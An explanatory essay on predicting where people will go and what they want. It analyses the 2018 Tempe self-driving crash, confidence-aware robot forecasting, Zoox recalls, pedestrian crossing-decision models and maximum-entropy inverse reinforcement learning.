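Suppose that, over a month, half the people leaving the office go to each café. Perhaps half of them always prefer the left one and half always prefer the right one, or perhaps everyone likes both equally and picks one on the way. If the footage doesn't identify individuals, the two cases look the same. Following individuals over several days would distinguish the two cases, because people with firm preferences would keep returning to the same café.

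Even then, someone who alternates between the cafés might be indifferent, or might have a reason each day that no camera recorded.

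## The Tempe crash and a goal the system did not consider

In the café example, the forecaster was overconfident because its list of possibilities left out a walker who hadn't decided. A similar gap contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. At about 10 p.m., a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber self-driving test car hit her at 63 km/h.

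The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 meters away. It tracked her the whole time, but its software never predicted that she would cross.

### How the software predicted paths

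The software labeled each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicyclist, a pedestrian or "other". It then generated possible paths for the object from the typical goal of that class and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. If it labeled an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it generally assigned it the goal of driving along that lane. It could assign a bicycle the same goal.

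The software assigned no goal to objects labeled "other." It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their speed and direction that they would cross, but only while it kept detecting them and labeling them as pedestrians.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history and started again as if the object were new.

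### From first detection to emergency

The woman was walking from the car's left to its right. The table shows how the software classified her. All the labels after the first came from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | First detection |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | No goal and no history |
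| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | New label, so no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Label kept, so the software used her history and a vehicle's goal |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Stationary, or along the left lane | Each change removed the history |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | New label, so no history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Label kept, so the software used her history and a bicycle's goal |
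| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | No goal and no history |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | New label, but with a goal from the start |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every path the software predicted for her stayed out of the car's way. The software then mistook her for a stationary object and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, there was no longer room to steer around her.

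Even then, the software predicted that a bicycle would travel along the car's lane rather than cross it. It detected an emergency only because the pedestrian was already in that lane.

The much simpler constant-velocity model would probably have done better, because it predicts that someone walking steadily across a road will keep crossing.

### Why the car did not brake

When the software detected an emergency, it held back from braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

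After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Braking without the delay would have helped, though perhaps not much, and an earlier prediction would have helped far more. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s². Based on the recorded speeds, braking this hard from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the car's speed at the point of collision from 63 km/h to an estimated 28 km/h. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have been going about 50 km/h.

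Uber's modified Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. In the simulations, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 variations and slowed the car to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

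The operator could also have prevented the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety practices, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs.

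Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, and it rarely checked the video of what operators were doing. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its software had no goal for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crosswalk, but the company knew that people do this. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained operators to watch for them, using motorized dummies on a closed course.

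### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h. The new software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It also kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It put a second person back in each car, added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and set up a separate safety department.

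Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognized the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her. The simulation doesn't show which change mattered most, because the new software both labeled her correctly and predicted her crossing.

Adding the goal of crossing might not have been enough by itself, because Uber added it for objects classified as pedestrians, and the old software never classified Elaine Herzberg as one.

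### A missing goal and a lost history

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *h* after observations *D* is proportional to P(D | h) P(h). Leaving out a goal amounts to setting its P(h) to 0, so its probability stays zero however well it explains the observations. The probabilities of the remaining hypotheses still sum to 1, so one of them can look nearly certain even when all of them fit badly.

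Suppose a forecaster considers only two possibilities for an object on the road, initially equally likely: it will travel along its lane or stay where it is. A step sideways has a probability of 0.02 under the first and 0.01 under the second. After three sideways steps, the forecaster assigns a probability of 89% to traveling along the lane. Now add crossing as a third possibility, with a prior probability of one in a thousand and a 0.6 probability of each sideways step. The probability of crossing rises to 4% after one step, 59% after two and 98% after three. Evidence can overcome a very small prior, but if the forecaster leaves crossing out, its probability stays at zero no matter how many sideways steps follow.

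Losing the tracking history is a different fault from leaving out a goal. If a forecaster includes crossing among the possible goals but discards its observations after every step, it might give crossing a probability of 4% after each of the first three steps, because the evidence never accumulates. Longer observation would help only if the forecaster kept its earlier observations. A forecaster that leaves out the correct goal could still be wrong even if it kept them all.

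The NTSB does not describe Uber's software as using Bayes' rule, and the software did not completely rule out crossing, since it could have inferred it from the movement of someone it consistently labeled a pedestrian. But the timeline offers some evidence that the missing goal mattered separately from the lack of tracking history. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept the label "bicycle" and so had some tracking history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. One second of walking is a short record, so a longer one might have changed the prediction.

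Acting on one label at a time made both faults worse. A forecaster could instead keep a probability for each label and average over them:

P(path | D) = Σ P(path | label, D) P(label | D)

A woman pushing a bicycle at night might then count as 50% bicycle, 30% pedestrian and 20% vehicle, and the forecast would still include a path across the road even when "pedestrian" was not the most likely label. Choosing only the most likely label temporarily gives the others a probability of zero.

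### Estimating how well the model fits

Engineers can add a goal once they notice it is missing, but they can't list everything a person might want to do on a street. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed that a robot should estimate how well its model fits the person it is observing and make its forecast less certain when the fit is poor.

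Their method uses the softmax choice model, but Fisac and colleagues interpret β as the robot's confidence in its model instead of the person's consistency. A person who walks straight towards a known goal makes high values of β more probable, and one who goes somewhere unexpected makes low values more probable. After each move, the robot updates its belief *b* about β:

bₜ₊₁(β) = P(uₜ | xₜ; β, g) bₜ(β) / Σ P(uₜ | xₜ; β′, g) bₜ(β′)

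Here *x*ₜ is the person's position, *u*ₜ is the move they make, *g* is the goal in the model, and the sum runs over about ten candidate values of β. With several possible goals, the robot updates a joint belief about β and *g*. Between updates it moves its belief about β slightly back towards equal probabilities, so recent moves count more than old ones.

To forecast the next move, the robot averages over its belief:

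P(u | x) = Σ P(u | x; β, g) b(β)

Suppose, for example, that a person can step towards a known goal, to the left, to the right or back, and that the model gives these moves values of 0, −1, −1 and −2. The robot starts with equal probabilities for β = 3 and β = 0.1, which gives a 59% chance of a step towards the goal. If the person then steps left twice, the probability of β = 3 falls to 3%, and the forecast becomes 30% towards the goal, 24% left, 24% right and 22% back.

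The robot has stopped relying on the goal, as Fisac and colleagues intended. But it gives a step to the right the same probability as another step to the left, even though the person has just gone left twice. The method can detect that the model is missing something without identifying what.

### The experiment with recorded walkers

Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking in three settings, for 48 walks in all. They replayed the recordings while a simulated quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone, flew to a destination in the same space. They compared their method with two versions that kept β fixed, one at a high value (10) and one at a low value (0.05).

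In the first setting, people walked straight to a goal that the drone's model included, and all three versions did about equally well. In the second, people walked around a coffee spill that the model didn't include. The new method generally kept the drone further from the person than either fixed version, and got it to its destination sooner.

The third setting is the closest to the Tempe crash. People walked to two goals on the robot's list and then back to their starting point, which wasn't on the list. All three versions kept about the same minimum distance from the person. The new method was several seconds faster, so it improved efficiency here but not safety. Fisac and colleagues conclude that the method gives safer and more efficient paths when there are unmodeled obstacles or goals, which overstates the result for goals.

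The drone's planner rejected any path with more than a 1% estimated chance of collision. To compute this estimate quickly, it used the highest risk at any single moment as the risk for the whole path, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. They expect frequent replanning to make up for this. Any safety guarantee also depends on the forecast being right about the person.

Conditions in the experiment were also much easier than on a road. It involved only one person at a time, and an infrared system located that person about 235 times a second. The drone's planned speed was at most 0.9 km/h. The walkers could not react to the drone because they had been recorded beforehand.

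To work in Tempe, a confidence estimate would have needed software that kept the woman's history each time it changed her label. The estimate builds up from a series of moves by the same person, so discarding her history would also have discarded the evidence that the model fit her movements poorly.

### Telling a missing goal from an erratic person

A low β can mean that someone is moving erratically or that they are heading purposefully for a place the model leaves out. The woman in Tempe was walking across the road, which is easy to predict if the system considers crossing as a possible goal. Treating her as erratic would have been safer than expecting her to follow the lane, but it would have ignored what her movement showed about where she was going.

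*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to robots that learn what people want. In one example, a robot arm could explain a demonstration only in terms of moving efficiently, keeping a cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. The demonstrator was instead keeping the cup away from a person's body. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over the combinations of the three concerns, with the lowest values of β, which correctly indicated that none of them explained the demonstration.

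Bobu and colleagues point out that this test can fail. A person may want something the model doesn't include while their behavior still fits one of the robot's hypotheses fairly well, and the robot will then mistake the difference for noise. This becomes more likely as the model gets richer, because a flexible model can fit almost any single demonstration. The robot would need many varied examples to reveal that no single explanation fits them all. A car approaching at 70 km/h also can't stop and ask the person what they meant, as a robot arm can.

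In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot that predicted a person's path from two possible goals. The person walked straight between them to a third. An ordinary Bayesian forecast gave too little probability to the middle path, and the robot collided with the person. Their method instead classes moves as likely or unlikely, then plans for every place the person could reach by likely moves, regardless of how probable each place is. With this method, the robot avoided the person both in simulation and in a test with a real robot and walker.

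The method worked because walking between two goals is much like walking towards either one. It can handle a goal missing from its list as long as it still rates the steps towards that goal as likely. But someone crossing a road moves at right angles to a vehicle following the lane. If the software considered only travel along the lane, it might rate her steps as unlikely and again leave the crossing out of its predictions.

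### How cautious a forecast can be

Later researchers have used confidence estimates in harder settings. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) extends the method to several robots and people. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) applies it to vehicles on highways, where a model may be slow to recognize a lane change.

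Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, made the calculation fast enough to forecast the movements of five people about 11 times a second. Their robot moved among people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 meters. At first it was too cautious because the forecasts filled most of the free space, so Lu and colleagues assigned almost no probability to fast movement by anyone the camera detected as standing still. This made the robot more useful, but people do set off suddenly, and the forecasts again gave that a near-zero probability. The robot could correct its forecast only after the person had started moving.

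Lu and colleagues also saw near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's behavior. People often changed course in response to the robot, and the model did not account for this.

Caution is more disruptive on a road. A car traveling as fast as the one in Tempe takes about 2.1 seconds to stop under maximum braking, and a person typically walks about three meters in that time. A car that could not predict where people were going would have to slow down for almost everyone within three meters of its lane, including people walking along the sidewalk. Slowing down is much easier to justify when an unpredictable person is already on the road, as the woman in Tempe was.

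Two recalls by Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, show opposite errors. In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas expected a car approaching from the side to keep going, so it slowed and steered right. According to Carrier Management (2025), the other car had stopped to let it pass, and the two collided. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" of the other vehicle's behavior. The driver may have meant to yield all along or decided to at the last moment, but a less confident prediction would have allowed for both.

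A month earlier, Zoox had recalled software that sometimes braked too hard because it wrongly predicted a collision. NHTSA found that hard braking had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. In one San Francisco incident, according to the recall documents, a motorcyclist weaving through traffic came up quickly behind a Zoox test vehicle and moved across its lane. The software predicted a collision that was not going to happen and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind.

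## Bias, preference or poor eyesight in crossing decisions

Pedestrians also have to predict what vehicles will do. When a faster and a slower car are the same number of seconds from a crossing, people are more likely to step out in front of the faster one. Earlier studies had repeatedly found this puzzling pattern, and Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2022) set out to explain it in *Explaining Unsafe Pedestrian Road Crossing Behaviours Using a Psychophysics-based Gap Acceptance Model*. Anyone inferring what pedestrians value from how they cross has to decide whether the pattern reflects a mistake, a preference or the limits of human eyesight.

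### Three explanations

People may misjudge when a car will arrive because they rely on its distance. A car that will arrive in 4.6 seconds is 32 meters away at 25 km/h and 64 meters away at 50 km/h, so the faster car can seem to leave more room. In 2014, the psychologist Tibor Petzoldt suggested that biased estimates of arrival time lead pedestrians to accept shorter time gaps in front of faster cars.

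People may also dislike objects that grow quickly in view, which psychologists call looming aversion. A car of width *W* at distance *d* fills an angle of about *W*/*d*. If it approaches at speed *v* and will arrive in τ = *d*/*v* seconds, that angle grows at a rate of

W v / d² = W / (v τ²)

If two cars are the same number of seconds away, the one going twice as fast appears to grow half as quickly. A car 1.8 meters wide and 4.6 seconds away grows by about 0.7 degrees a second at 25 km/h and 0.35 at 50 km/h. Someone who finds this looming unpleasant would therefore mind the faster car less. Looming could also mislead people about the danger, which would make it another source of error.

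Finally, the pattern may be a sensible response to noisy vision. Nobody can see exactly how far away a car is or how fast it is going. If people's estimates of arrival time are less reliable for slow cars, they have good reason to leave a larger margin when crossing in front of one.

A car maker that wanted to help pedestrians would respond differently in each case. People who misjudge fast cars need a warning. People who dislike a car looming toward them would prefer it to slow down early, even when they already have time to cross. People with poor eyesight would benefit from a clear signal of what the car is doing.

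### Twenty people at a virtual crossing

Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, argue that the pattern can be a rational adaptation to noisy vision. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 20 people stood at a zebra crossing in virtual reality. When a participant looked to the right, a car appeared and approached at 25 or 50 km/h, starting 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 seconds away. Participants pressed a button when they felt safe to cross, and the simulation then moved them across the road at walking speed, which removed differences in how fast people walk.

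Each participant faced each of 14 approaches once, for 280 trials across all participants. In six of the approaches the car kept a constant speed, and in the other eight it braked and stopped four or eight meters short of the participant. The car followed its program whatever the participant did.

People took longer gaps much more often than short ones. They also crossed more often in front of the faster car when the gap was 4.6 or 6.9 seconds, but with so few trials the evidence was weak (p = 0.057 and 0.077). For the 4.6-second gap, the effect was clearer in the timing of the button presses.

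When the car braked from only 2.3 seconds away, the pattern reversed and people crossed sooner in front of the slower car. They may have taken its low speed as a sign that it was giving way. Tian's doctoral thesis reports that pedestrians tend to interpret low speeds this way early in an encounter, whether or not the car is slowing down.

### A simulated pedestrian with noisy eyesight

Wang and colleagues built a simulated pedestrian with imperfect eyesight and a reward function, then used a learning program to find the best way for it to cross. They call behavior that is the best possible within such limits "boundedly optimal".

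The eyesight model starts from the fact that a person looking along a road sees a distant car slightly below the horizon, at an angle that depends on its distance. The simulated pedestrian receives this angle with a random error of typical size σ. If *h* is the height of the eyes (1.6 meters), *d* the distance to the car and *d*ₗ its distance along the road, the typical error in the car's position is

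σₓ = dₗ × [1 − h / (d × tan(arctan(h/d) + σ))]

A distant car appears close to the horizon, so a small error in judging its angle below the horizon causes a large error in judging its distance. An error of 0.01 radians, about half a degree, shifts the estimated position of a car 32 meters away by about 5 meters, and that of a car 64 meters away by about 18 meters.

A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, combines the new reading with the earlier ones every tenth of a second. It estimates the car's position and speed, and the uncertainty of each. The simulated pedestrian uses these estimates to decide whether to cross or wait. If it crosses, it starts after a delay of about 0.6 seconds and walks at the participants' speed.

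A collision earns −20 points. A safe crossing earns

20 − 0.01 t − c / τ̂

where *t* is the time taken, τ̂ is the estimated time until the car arrives, and *c* is the strength of the looming penalty. With *c* = 10, setting off when the car is 2.3 seconds away costs 4.4 points, compared with 1.5 points at 6.9 seconds. Wang and colleagues chose the 20s by hand after some initial testing, and limited the total to between −20 and 20.

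The program learns by trial and error. For each situation *s* and choice *a*, it keeps an estimate *Q* of the reward to expect, and repeatedly moves that estimate towards

r + 0.99 × max Q(s′, a′)

where *r* is the reward just received and *s*′ is the next situation. Over tens of thousands of simulated crossings, choices that lead to collisions or needless waiting lose value. Some of the training cars were only one second away, because otherwise the program could have done well by always crossing immediately.

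Wang and colleagues trained the network without human data. They gave it σ and *c* as inputs, so a single network learned to cross with any combination of the two. They then simulated a grid of combinations and, for each participant, picked the one that made that person's 14 responses most probable.

### How well each version fitted

Wang and colleagues compared a version of the model with perfect eyesight and no looming penalty to versions with imperfect eyesight, a looming penalty, or both. The table includes their scores on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of fitted values and *L* is the probability of the observed responses under the model. Lower is better, and each extra fitted value adds 2 to the score, so including it helps only if it improves the fit enough to offset that increase.

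| Version | Fitted values | AIC | Average error in mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect eyesight, no looming penalty | 0 | 2578 | 2.90 s |
| Looming penalty only | 20 | 1227 | 0.94 s |
| Noisy eyesight only | 20 | 1215 | 1.30 s |
| Both, fitted to each person | 40 | 1146 | 0.34 s |
| Both, same values for everyone | 2 | 1098 | 0.36 s |

With perfect eyesight and no looming penalty, the simulated pedestrian crossed at once in all 14 approaches. With only a looming penalty, it took longer gaps more often but treated fast and slow cars alike. With only noisy eyesight, it crossed more often in front of the faster car at 4.6 seconds but, unlike people, didn't tend to cross sooner when a braking car stopped further away. With both, it reproduced all of these patterns.

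This comparison does not fairly test whether looming explains the speed effect. The penalty depends on 1/τ, which is the rate at which the car's image grows divided by the image's size. Two cars with the same arrival time have the same 1/τ whatever their speeds, so with perfect eyesight this penalty could never favor crossing in front of the faster car. A penalty on the growth rate itself would, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

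The AIC scores also depend on how well the training worked. Wang and colleagues trained a separate network for each combination of σ and *c*, with the same assumptions as the combined version. These networks had an AIC of 1225, no better than with noisy eyesight alone. Their error in mean crossing time stayed low, at 0.39 seconds, which is stronger evidence that including both assumptions helps.

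We can learn little about individuals from the fitted values. Giving each participant their own σ and *c* added 38 values and raised the log-likelihood, ln *L*, by 14. If all 20 people had been identical, 38 extra values would typically have raised it by about 19 by fitting chance variation. The AIC is also lower with one pair of values for everyone.

Eyesight and preference can also offset each other in this model. Averaged over all the approaches, a stronger looming penalty made the simulated pedestrian cross later, while more visual noise made it cross slightly earlier. A person who tends to wait could therefore have a strong dislike of looming or unusually good eyesight. The effect of noise surprised Wang and colleagues. They suggest that someone who sees clearly can time their crossing to avoid looming, while someone who sees poorly does better to cross quickly.

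### Why noise favors the faster car

An earlier version of the model, with noisy eyesight but no looming penalty, also crossed more often in front of faster cars. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) found in *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations* that the model's first estimates of arrival time varied more for slower cars, which would make caution in front of them sensible.

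The extra spread seems to come from an assumption about the pedestrian's first guess of the car's speed. In both papers, the typical error in this guess is the same for fast and slow cars, and equals the spread of speeds in the simulated traffic. For the experiment's two speeds, that is about 3.5 meters per second, which is half the slow car's speed but a quarter of the fast car's. If a car is 4.6 seconds away, an error of this size leads the pedestrian to estimate 3.1 or 9.2 seconds for the slow car, and 3.7 or 6.1 seconds for the fast car, depending on the direction of the error.

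Noise in the viewing angle, by contrast, makes the fast car's arrival time harder to judge. In the example above, the position errors of 5 and 18 meters equal 0.8 seconds of travel for the slow car and 1.3 seconds for the fast one. If people's errors in judging speed are proportional to the speed, the slow car would no longer be harder to judge, and noisy eyesight might not produce the pattern. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why the behavior is optimal in their model.

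Their result shows that the pattern can arise without anyone misusing information, which is a good reason not to call it a bias just because it depends on speed. But they also call the behavior "entirely rational" given the nature of human vision, which the fit can't establish. They assumed most of the reward and fitted the rest, so they have found one sufficient explanation. Someone who misjudges distance could press the button at the same moments, and behavior alone can't separate how people plan from what they want.

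### Rewards chosen by hand

Related models use the same kind of noisy eyesight with different rewards. *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) added the effort of changing walking speed and compared crossings by day and at night. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2025) trained a simulated pedestrian and driver together, so that each could respond to the other. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026, led by a different Wang) trained a simulated pedestrian for a driving simulator with several lanes of traffic.

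| Model | Safe crossing | Collision | Cost of time | Penalty for closeness or looming | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 200 | −200 | Fixed | None | None |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024, virtual reality | 20 | −20 | Fixed | Looming, fitted | None |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024, day and night | 20 | −20 | Fitted | Looming, fitted | Fitted |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025, with driver | 40 | −40 | Fixed | None | Fitted |
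| Wang and colleagues, 2026, simulator | 40 | −120 | Fixed | 3 points within 3 meters of a vehicle | Fixed costs for running and stepping back |

Some of these differences don't matter, because dividing every reward in the 2023 model by ten would turn 200 and −200 into 20 and −20 without changing which choice is best. But the time penalty would still be at least five times as large as in the virtual-reality model.

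Tripling the collision penalty relative to the reward for crossing changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose that waiting for the car to pass reduces the reward for a safe crossing by 1%. If the collision penalty equals the full reward, crossing now is worthwhile when the risk of a collision is below 1 in 200. If the penalty is three times the reward, the risk has to be below 1 in 400.

A looming penalty is a more fundamental difference because it can make a pedestrian wait even when crossing is certain to be safe. A penalty on effort can make someone walk steadily when speeding up would save time. Two models could match the same button presses and still predict different behavior on an icy road or in front of a car that is guaranteed to stop.

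Part of the simulated pedestrian's impatience comes from the learning rule rather than the reward function. The rule's factor of 0.99 makes a reward 1% less valuable for every tenth of a second it is delayed. One second of waiting therefore takes about 1.9 points off a reward of 20, while the explicit time penalty takes off at most 0.1. A reader who looked only at the reward function would badly underestimate how much this pedestrian dislikes waiting.

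The speed effect appears in the 2023 model, the virtual-reality model and the 2026 simulator model, so it doesn't depend on one particular reward. However, Wang, Ebel and colleagues have not yet tested which parts of their model produce which behavior, and they acknowledge that they specified the reward themselves. A vehicle hit their simulated pedestrian in 7.5% of episodes, compared with 23.3% for the simulator's standard pedestrian, but real pedestrians are hit far less often than either.

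### Changing what people can see

If noisy eyesight causes the speed effect, making cars harder to see should change how people cross even when the traffic stays the same. The day-and-night study comes closest to testing this. It used an experiment from *Crossing in the dark* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 people walked across a virtual road between two approaching cars. The cars traveled at 25 or 30 mph, 3 or 5 seconds apart, in the same combinations by day and at night.

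People again crossed more often in front of faster cars, and this time the evidence was strong (p < 0.001). When the second car did not brake, the odds of someone crossing before it were about 36% lower at night.

Wang and colleagues fitted two levels of visual noise to each participant, one for day and one for night, and kept that person's reward the same in both. Their model reproduced the drop in crossings at night. They had expected darkness to reduce crossings by adding noise, which would make people more cautious, but they found no clear correlation between the fitted noise and how often people crossed. They also estimated a single speed effect for day and night together, so their analysis doesn't show whether darkness made it stronger.

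The experiment also changed more than visibility. At night the streetlights and headlights were on, which can make an approaching car easier to notice. Participants reported feeling less safe in the dark, possibly for reasons unrelated to their own eyesight. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who faced glare and had their own headlights dipped recognized only 5% of pedestrians dressed in black. Someone used to real streets may wait at night because drivers might not see them.

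Researchers can also change people's eyesight directly. *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia* (2025) compared people who had lost half their visual field, people with a simulated version of this loss and people with normal vision. Those with the simulated loss took longer to cross than people with normal vision when cars traveled at 50 km/h, but there was no clear difference at 30 km/h. Losing half the visual field is different from judging distance less precisely, so the study doesn't test the noise in Wang and colleagues' model.

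A better experiment could show people exactly how many seconds away each car is. If they then treated fast and slow cars alike, the original pattern probably came from misjudgment or noisy vision. If they still favored the faster car, a dislike of looming would become a more likely explanation. Researchers could also vary the vehicle's width while keeping its speed and distance the same, because a wider vehicle grows faster in view but arrives no sooner. However, people might fear a truck for other reasons.

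Separating misjudgment from a sensible response to noise is harder. Researchers could first measure how precisely each person judges arrival times, without asking them to cross. They could then pay participants for quick crossings, fine them for collisions, and calculate the most each person could expect to earn with their eyesight. Someone who earned less than that by taking too many risks with fast cars would be making an error. None of the five modeling papers includes such a test. They either fitted the visual noise to crossing behavior or assumed its size.

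### Why build in psychology at all

Training a network to copy recorded behavior would avoid all these assumptions. Wang, Dogar and Markkula argue that built-in knowledge of human limits helps when there are few recordings. They had recordings of only 34 encounters between a pedestrian and a car at a crossing in Leeds. The model with limits on both eyesight and movement missed the recorded positions by an average of 2.9 meters, compared with 5.2 meters for a version without these limits and 5.9 meters for a network trained to copy the recordings.

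The ranking on their main measure of fit stayed the same when they fitted the models to two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. But copying is a weak baseline with so few examples, and they didn't compare their model with the constant-velocity forecast, which has outperformed many learned models elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues also warn about methods that estimate rewards from behavior. These methods usually assume that people know exactly where everything is, so the estimated rewards may misrepresent how road users decide. If someone waits because they can't tell how fast a car is going, a method that assumes perfect eyesight will attribute the wait to something else, such as a strong fear of cars. A model that leaves out eyesight therefore assumes that it is perfect, which is less plausible than assuming moderate noise.

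This is a good reason to include perceptual limits, but it doesn't show that any particular reward is correct. Wang, Dogar and Markkula tried to estimate the time penalty from the recordings as well, but training became much slower and less stable, so they kept the value they had chosen by hand.

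## Learning reward functions from people on the move

Researchers wrote most of the rewards in the crossing models by hand. They have also used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate rewards from the recorded journeys of taxi drivers, pedestrians and Google Maps users.

### Matching what travelers do on average

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the method behind most of this work in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each path by its features, such as miles of highway, miles of local road and number of left turns. Each feature *f* has a weight θ, and the reward of a path is the weighted sum

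R(path) = θ₁ f₁ + θ₂ f₂ + …

Among all paths with the same start and destination, the probability of each is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

where *Z* is the sum of exp(R) over all those paths. To learn the weights, a computer starts with a guess, calculates the average feature counts the model predicts, and compares them with the travelers' averages. It then adjusts each weight in proportion to

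observed average of f − predicted average of f

and repeats this until the two averages match.

Suppose two routes differ only in that one includes a hard left turn, and 27% of drivers take the route with the turn. With a weight of 0 on hard left turns, the model predicts 50%. The difference is 0.27 − 0.50 = −0.23, so the weight falls. It settles at about −1, where the model predicts exp(−1) / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.27.

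Many probability distributions reproduce the same averages. The exponential formula gives the one with the highest entropy, so it makes no path more likely than the averages require.

Matching average feature counts also guarantees that a model earns the same average reward as the travelers, provided their true reward is a weighted sum of the same features. Average reward then depends only on the average feature counts, so the guarantee holds whatever the true weights are. This is useful for imitating the travelers, but it also means that a model can earn as much reward as they do with the wrong weights.

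The softmax choice model applies the exponential to one action at a time, so its predictions can differ from those of the maximum-entropy model. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them begin with the same turn. A driver who chooses turn by turn, judging each turn by the best route that follows it, takes the route that begins differently half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

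Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The models used 22 features and received the start and destination of each of 7,403 test trips. A model that always predicted the fastest route, based on each road's speed, matched 72% of the distance driven. The maximum-entropy model matched 79%, and the turn-by-turn model 77%. Most of the drivers' behavior could therefore be predicted by assuming they were in a hurry, and the learned weights improved the predictions moderately.

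### Inferring a destination from part of a journey

Suppose someone has traveled from A to B and their destination *d* is unknown. Let Z(B→d) be the sum of exp(R) over all paths from B to *d*. Adding up every way of finishing the journey gives the probability that someone going to *d* would begin like this:

P(A→B | d) = exp(R(A→B)) × Z(B→d) / Z(A→d)

The first factor is the same for every destination, so it cancels when we apply Bayes' rule:

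P(d | A→B) ∝ [Z(B→d) / Z(A→d)] × P(d)

The ratio in brackets is large if the journey so far has brought the person closer to *d*, and small if it has taken them out of their way.

For example, suppose that 80% of the people at A are going to a station and 20% to a bakery, and that each minute of walking costs one unit of reward. The bakery is four minutes away through a park or six by the street. The station is seven minutes away through the park or five by the street. Someone walks for one minute to the park gate, B. The products are then

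bakery: e⁻³ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) × 0.2 ≈ 0.48

station: e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁷ + e⁻⁵) × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

and the probability of the bakery is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.26) ≈ 65%. If each minute cost two units, the same walk to the gate would make it 93%, because fewer people would go to the station through the park. An error in the reward function therefore leads to an error in the inferred destination.

*Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections* (Shen, Habibi and How, 2018) describes how a model can become confident in the wrong goal if its reward depends only on the surface underfoot. Under that reward, the best path consists of straight lines that bend only where the surface changes, but real people walk in curves. In the paper's example, the start of a curved walk to one goal lines up with the ideal path to another, so the model becomes confident in the second goal. Shen and colleagues corrected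 this by making the reward depend on nearby surfaces as well and by penalizing sharp turns.

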